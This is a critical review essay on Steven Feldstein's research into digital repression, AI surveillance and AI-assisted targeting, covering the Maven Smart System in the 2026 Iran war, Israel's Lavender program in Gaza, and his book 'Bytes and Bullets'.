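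Myanmar's generals cut off internet access during their coup in February 2021. In *Issues on the Frontlines of Technology and Politics*, a collection Feldstein edited that year, Sarah Gordon wrote about how the army used technology to keep its own soldiers loyal, a problem Feldstein had stressed in 2019. Covid-19 gave governments a public health reason to track people's movements, and Feldstein warned in the book that the extra surveillance might outlast the pandemic in countries such as Russia, China, Thailand and Turkey.

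### What Feldstein recommends

The book's last chapter discusses how to make repression more damaging to the rulers who use it. Activists can hurt their reputations, press foreign governments for sanctions, and target the companies that supply them. Feldstein also wants democracies to set clearer standards for technology companies, partly to help the companies refuse a dictator's demands.

Feldstein expects little from export controls on their own. He argues that once a technology is on the open market for general use, it is nearly impossible to stop other countries from getting it and building repressive systems with it. This is convincing for cameras, cloud storage and smartphones, but less so for spyware, which comes from a limited number of firms and has few lawful buyers other than governments. Controls on spyware could still do some good if the governments that buy it were willing to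 enforce them.

In his 2022 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, Feldstein urged democracies to agree on norms for AI surveillance and to give civil society groups a real part in writing them. So many democracies use these systems that the norms would apply to a large number of cameras, but they would not directly help people in autocracies such as Iran or Turkmenistan.

The EU's AI Act was the most ambitious attempt to turn such norms into law. In a 2023 article in the journal *Democratization*, Feldstein asked whether the Act, then a draft, would influence norms worldwide. The Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and restricted live facial recognition by police in public places. But police can still use it to look for missing people and suspects in serious crimes,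 and the Act does not apply to national security. Most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

Even a strict European law would need other countries to copy it, and by 2025 Feldstein thought governments were losing interest in common standards. In his introduction to the essay collection *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2025), he described the US vice president, JD Vance, telling a summit in Paris that America would resist other countries' efforts to regulate its technology. The Biden administration had promoted "digital solidarity" among countries that respect rights. Feldstein concluded, "Digital solidarity is out. Tech sovereignty is in." If he is right, democracies have become much less likely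 to take the joint action that most of his remedies require.

The same collection has an essay by Feldstein and McKenzie Carrier on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, then associated with Elon Musk. They warn that the way it used AI could "destroy institutions, wipe out accountability, and enable corruption to flourish." In 2019 Feldstein had thought established democracies had the checks to contain such abuses. An earlier collection, *New Digital Dilemmas* (2023), had widened his subject from autocrats to the power of online platforms and the rivalry between states.

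### The rise since 2021

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, which introduces a further set of essays, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the mean digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. They report increases in highly repressive states such as China, Russia and Myanmar, and in countries that had scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

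Feldstein and Joshi give a different mean for each year and do not specify in their introduction which one the 91 countries exceed. If they compared the 2025 scores with the 2025 mean, the count does not show whether repression rose, because every country could get worse by the same amount and the count would stay at 86. If they used the 2021 mean for both years, five more countries exceeded the same threshold in 2025 than in 2021.

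The rise in the mean also looks small. Factor analysis usually produces scores with a mean of zero across the whole dataset and a standard deviation of about one. If Feldstein kept that scale, the global mean rose by about 4 percent of a standard deviation in four years. Slightly harsher scoring by the experts would be enough to produce a rise of that size.

The increases in democracies need particularly careful interpretation. One of the eight items in the January 2026 version covers false information from political parties, which can include opposition parties. If the new scores use the same items, a country's score could rise because its parties spread more false information, even without any repression by the state.

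Feldstein and Joshi write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the rise. They argue that it lets security agencies search messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people can, and that the falling cost of running advanced models puts this within reach of less capable states. The point about cost is new, and it qualifies what Feldstein told Congress's commission about African governments in 2020. A cheap model that can read intercepted messages might now do some of the work those governments had no analysts to do.

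The argument is plausible, but none of the eight items measures AI, so a rise in the score cannot show that AI was the cause. Testing the argument would require comparing countries that adopted AI surveillance with similar countries that did not, before and after adoption. Feldstein and Joshi also say that in 2021 a small number of repressive states were the main users of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the AIGS Index, which had already found AI surveillance in dozens of countries, most of them democracies.

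Individual cases do support them. According to The Signal (2023), the authorities in Moscow first used facial recognition to identify people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine, they used it to stop people on their way to protest, and later to pick up opponents whenever they wanted. But it is hard to separate AI from the rest of the system. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes AI as one layer among several, alongside biometric databases and internet filtering, and points out that people in China protest despite all of them.

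In a 2021 interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Feldstein predicted that autocrats and their opponents would keep playing "cat-and-mouse" with new technology. He and Joshi give three recent examples of the opponents winning. In Hungary, evidence of official corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove Viktor Orbán in 2026. In Bangladesh and Nepal, young protesters organised with smartphones and social media and forced their leaders out. These examples show the success of phones and social media but provide little evidence about AI. Both Asian governments had tried digital repression first. Bangladesh shut down the internet in July 2024, and its prime minister fled the country less than a month later. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, which helped set off the protests that brought it down within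 a week.

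## AI in war, from Ukraine to Iran, 2022–2026

Feldstein (2022), in *Disentangling The Digital Battlefield*, argued that technology had helped Ukraine offset Russia's larger military after the 2022 invasion, particularly by letting ordinary people take part in the fighting. Ukrainians who had used the government app Diia to pay parking tickets and report potholes now used it to send the army photos and locations of Russian tanks. In the town of Voznesensk, volunteers directed artillery fire by sending coordinates over the messaging app Viber, and the fleeing Russians left behind nearly 30 of their 43 vehicles.

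The claim has held up, though the advantage may not last. Feldstein and Ford (2025), in *The Digital in War*, extended it to cheap, expendable weapons that are "good enough", such as the sea drones Ukraine used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They also described rebels in Myanmar who built drones from 3D-printed frames and old Chinese farm drones and used them to do significant damage to government forces. The junta then imported better drones from China and Russia, trained its own operators and kept its air superiority. In the same collection, Nate Allen asks why digital innovation has not produced decisive victories. He thinks wars such as Ukraine's look stalemated because each side keeps adapting to the other.

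Feldstein (2023) wrote in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War*, an article for the journal *Survival*, that the potential impact of generative AI was enormous and that people were speculating about it with "few hard facts". He was right on both counts. By 2026 the US military was using a large language model in its targeting software during a major war, and the public still had no figures on how often that software was wrong.

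### How Maven prepares a target

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In May, Feldstein (2026) wrote about both sides' methods in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*. Iran's methods resembled Ukraine's. A Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 to make, while defenders normally fire two Patriot interceptors, at about $3.7 million each, to be sure of stopping one incoming threat.

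The American side relied on the Maven Smart System, the US military's software, run by the data company Palantir, for combining intelligence and preparing targets. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Two detailed accounts, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026), describe roughly the following process:

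1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
3. With three clicks, an operator turns a point on the map into a formal detection and sends it into the targeting queue. The screen looks like project-management software, with a column for each stage of the decision.
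4. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel, time to strike and similar constraints, and an officer picks one.
5. The target package, which includes coordinates and a recommended weapon, goes to an officer for approval. Baker adds that for some users the software can send it directly to execution.
6. After the strike, staff use drone or satellite images to assess the damage.

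According to Feldstein, Maven also drafted "automated legal justifications" for strikes.

Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was added later. CSIS explains that language models let analysts question the system in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can also use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

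Feldstein wrongly dates Claude's addition to Maven to 2023, and writes that Maven could then combine intelligence from many sources in one interface. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they were bringing Claude to US defence agencies, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Maven could already combine sources by then, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) had described this in August. Baker goes further and argues that no language model detects targets, fuses sensor data or matches weapons to targets, and that the debate about Claude has distracted people from Maven itself. But CSIS cites an anonymous official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, so Claude may have considerably affected the pace of the war even if it found no targets.

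Feldstein describes Maven as powered by Claude "for now" because the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic. The company had refused to remove terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then banned Claude, but it was still in Maven when the war began, according to The News International, which cited a Washington Post story.

### Speed and human review

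US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by the ceasefire. Feldstein argues that this pace harmed civilians. Maven compresses the kill chain, meaning the steps from detecting a military target to striking it, by cutting out steps and people. Some of those steps wasted time, such as copying targets from one spreadsheet to another. Others were deliberate checks, such as a sign-off before a target moved to the next phase. If the military removes both kinds and leaves an officer about seventy seconds per package, he writes, the officer will tend to approve it even when confidence in the target is low, leading to more errors and more civilian deaths.

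In 2019 Feldstein argued that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer secret police. In war, replacing people with AI worries him because those people might have noticed a mistake.

Maven's supporters expect the opposite effect on judgement. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them more time to think, but commanders may use the time saved to ask for more targets.

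Feldstein's evidence on staffing comes from army exercises. He writes that 2,000 people produced about 20,000 strikes in the 2003 Iraq war, and that by 2020 twenty soldiers using Maven could handle the same volume. Probasco, drawing on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024, found that an army team of about 20 had matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. They test speed well but give little evidence of whether a small team would notice that a building had become a school.

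Feldstein takes the figure of seventy seconds from a 2024 goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which he equates with "one decision every 72 seconds". But at that rate, one person would have only 3.6 seconds for each decision. Each person would have 72 seconds if 20 people worked in parallel, which is how Baker presents the figure. The rate was also a goal, not a record of what anyone had done. Probasco wrote that army leaders hoped to reach it, and that the decisions would include dismissing targets as well as choosing them.

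The first day in Iran was much slower than that. At about 42 strikes an hour, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have had nearly half an hour for each target. More than three months into the war, Feldstein repeated the figure of seventy seconds in a panel discussion held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he derives it from a thousand strikes in a day, taken one after another. That would allow 86 seconds per strike, and only if one person reviewed them all.

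Half an hour is not a good estimate either, because the military has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Reviewers must also have looked at targets they rejected. If they rejected nine for every one that US forces struck, 20 reviewers would have had about three minutes for each target. But planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Feldstein could be right that reviews were too short, but these numbers are not enough to show it.

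### The comparison with Gaza

The evidence for hurried approval is better in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, a +972 Magazine and Local Call investigation of an AI program of that name. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, such as whom they communicated with. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers decided how high a rating made someone a potential target.

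At its peak the system flagged 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Feldstein's figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10 percent errors all come from this investigation.

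The Israeli military denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch (2024), in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when or where the army used such tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, also says that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

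If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real affiliation with Hamas. Feldstein infers that Israel presumably killed or wounded thousands of civilians by mistake. That inference depends on how many of those people Israel bombed and how many others were with them. The error rate would also change with the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

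Commanders had decided in advance to accept many of the other deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and it usually bombed these men at home at night, with their families. Even if Lavender had identified every operative correctly, these strikes would still have killed those families.

The 10 percent figure is also of little use for judging Maven. Lavender estimates whether a person belongs to an armed group, while Maven's computer vision looks for physical objects, and a missile launcher is easier to define than a member of Hamas. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Feldstein called the Israeli systems similar to Maven but acknowledged that he did not know the error rate in Iran. He wanted the military to check how many of the targets it had generated were legitimate and how many it had struck effectively, and to be more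 open about the results.

### Minab and the approval of targets

For Iran, Feldstein relies mostly on reports of damage. The New York Times verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, while the Iranian Red Crescent counted 763 schools and 316 healthcare facilities. These counts show that the war was very destructive for civilians, but not which strikes used AI or how many of the buildings were intended targets. Israel may also have caused some of the damage.

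The worst known case is the elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where an American strike on the first morning of the war killed at least 175 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Central Command would not discuss whether AI had a role. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards base, and Baker writes that a US intelligence database, last updated in 2013 or earlier, still classed it as military. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he considers AI's role unclear.

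Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, spoke on the same panel as Feldstein. He stressed that he had few facts, but he thought the school was on a standing list of targets and that people had failed to notice that the site had changed. He suggested that AI might one day prevent such mistakes by flagging sources, such as Google Maps, that show a school at the location. Feldstein replied that the reviewers seemed inclined to accept the information in front of them, whether a person or a machine had produced it, and might not have had time to ask how old it was.

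More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check another source. Baker describes NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Several reviews had approved the target, but each relied on the one before, and the military's database did not show that the embassy had moved. Baker's best evidence for slowing down comes from the 2003 Iraq war. On shifts led by British officers, who stopped to reconsider the risks before approving strikes, there was no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage. This supports Feldstein, but the British also had stricter rules of engagement, so the slower pace may not fully explain the result.

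Shanahan said that AI may help find a target, but somebody must then nominate it, and a human, usually a three-star commander, decides whether to strike. For targets that appear suddenly on the battlefield, this process can take less than ten minutes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promising that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Feldstein's objection still applies, because a human can make the final decision without seriously considering it. Shanahan shared this concern. He said that if commanders press their staff for ever more targets, the staff may start rubber-stamping them.

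The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons do not prevent this. Shanahan explained that Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, even if they use AI. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires two senior reviews of such weapons, one before design and one before fielding. Since a human approves Maven's targets, these reviews do not seem to apply to it. Shanahan also mentioned no minimum time for approval.

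Speed can do harm even when every target is lawful. Feldstein cites the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, who fears that the pace and scale of AI targeting will erode the idea that militaries should avoid unnecessary destruction. Shanahan doubted that a thousand targets a day was worth boasting about, since ten might be enough if they were the right ones. Feldstein proposes slowing targeting wherever human oversight has become largely symbolic.

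The panel was more cautious about drones. According to the transcript, Feldstein said that few drones had used AI until recently and that he knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere in the world, though another panellist credited the remark about swarms to Shanahan. In Ukraine, one operator might control five or even ten drones at once, but those drones did not coordinate an attack among themselves. Most of Iran's attack drones flew pre-programmed routes.

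### *Bytes and Bullets*

Feldstein's book *Bytes and Bullets*, published in the United States in September 2026, explains how America's rivals acquired such weapons. According to The Spectator's *The West has become its own worst enemy* (2026), he argues that after the Cold War the United States shared the technologies that had helped it win, which few great powers had done before. GPS, integrated circuits and the forerunner of the internet tied other countries to an American-led order, but they also armed its enemies. The drone that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base near the Syrian border, in January 2024 depended on technologies of this kind. Private companies have since spread AI, satellite internet and advanced chips further, and Feldstein thinks Western governments have a "blind spot" because they do not look there for new threats.

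Iran is an awkward case for this thesis. In an interview summarised in New Books Network's *Steve Feldstein, "Bytes and Bullets"*, Feldstein traces its military innovation to decades of sanctions, the opposite of open sharing. Both explanations can be true, because sanctions gave Iran a reason to build its own weapons and the open market supplied many of the parts. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official on the Council panel, said that Shahed drones that crashed in Ukraine contained off-the-shelf parts from Europe, China and the United States. Feldstein added that Chinese factories were selling drone components to both Russia and Ukraine, which fits his 2019 view that Chinese exporters mainly wanted to make money.

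Feldstein wants governments to recognise that they are already in a new technology cold war and to act quickly. He told New Books Network that the United States was making "unforced errors" and hollowing out the basic research its lead depends on, so restoring that research is an obvious first step. He has little hope of a treaty. In May he had quoted Volodymyr Zelensky's call for global rules on AI in weapons, but Kirkus Reviews' review of *Bytes and Bullets* (2026) quotes him as calling the prospect of an agreement to limit these technologies "vanishingly small".

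Both reviews were favourable. Kirkus Reviews recommended the book to policy wonks but thought its scenarios should frighten almost everyone. The Spectator called it compelling and praised its research, its tables and its thriller-like pace. Neither reviewer asks whether keeping American technology secret would have stopped Iran from building cheap drones.
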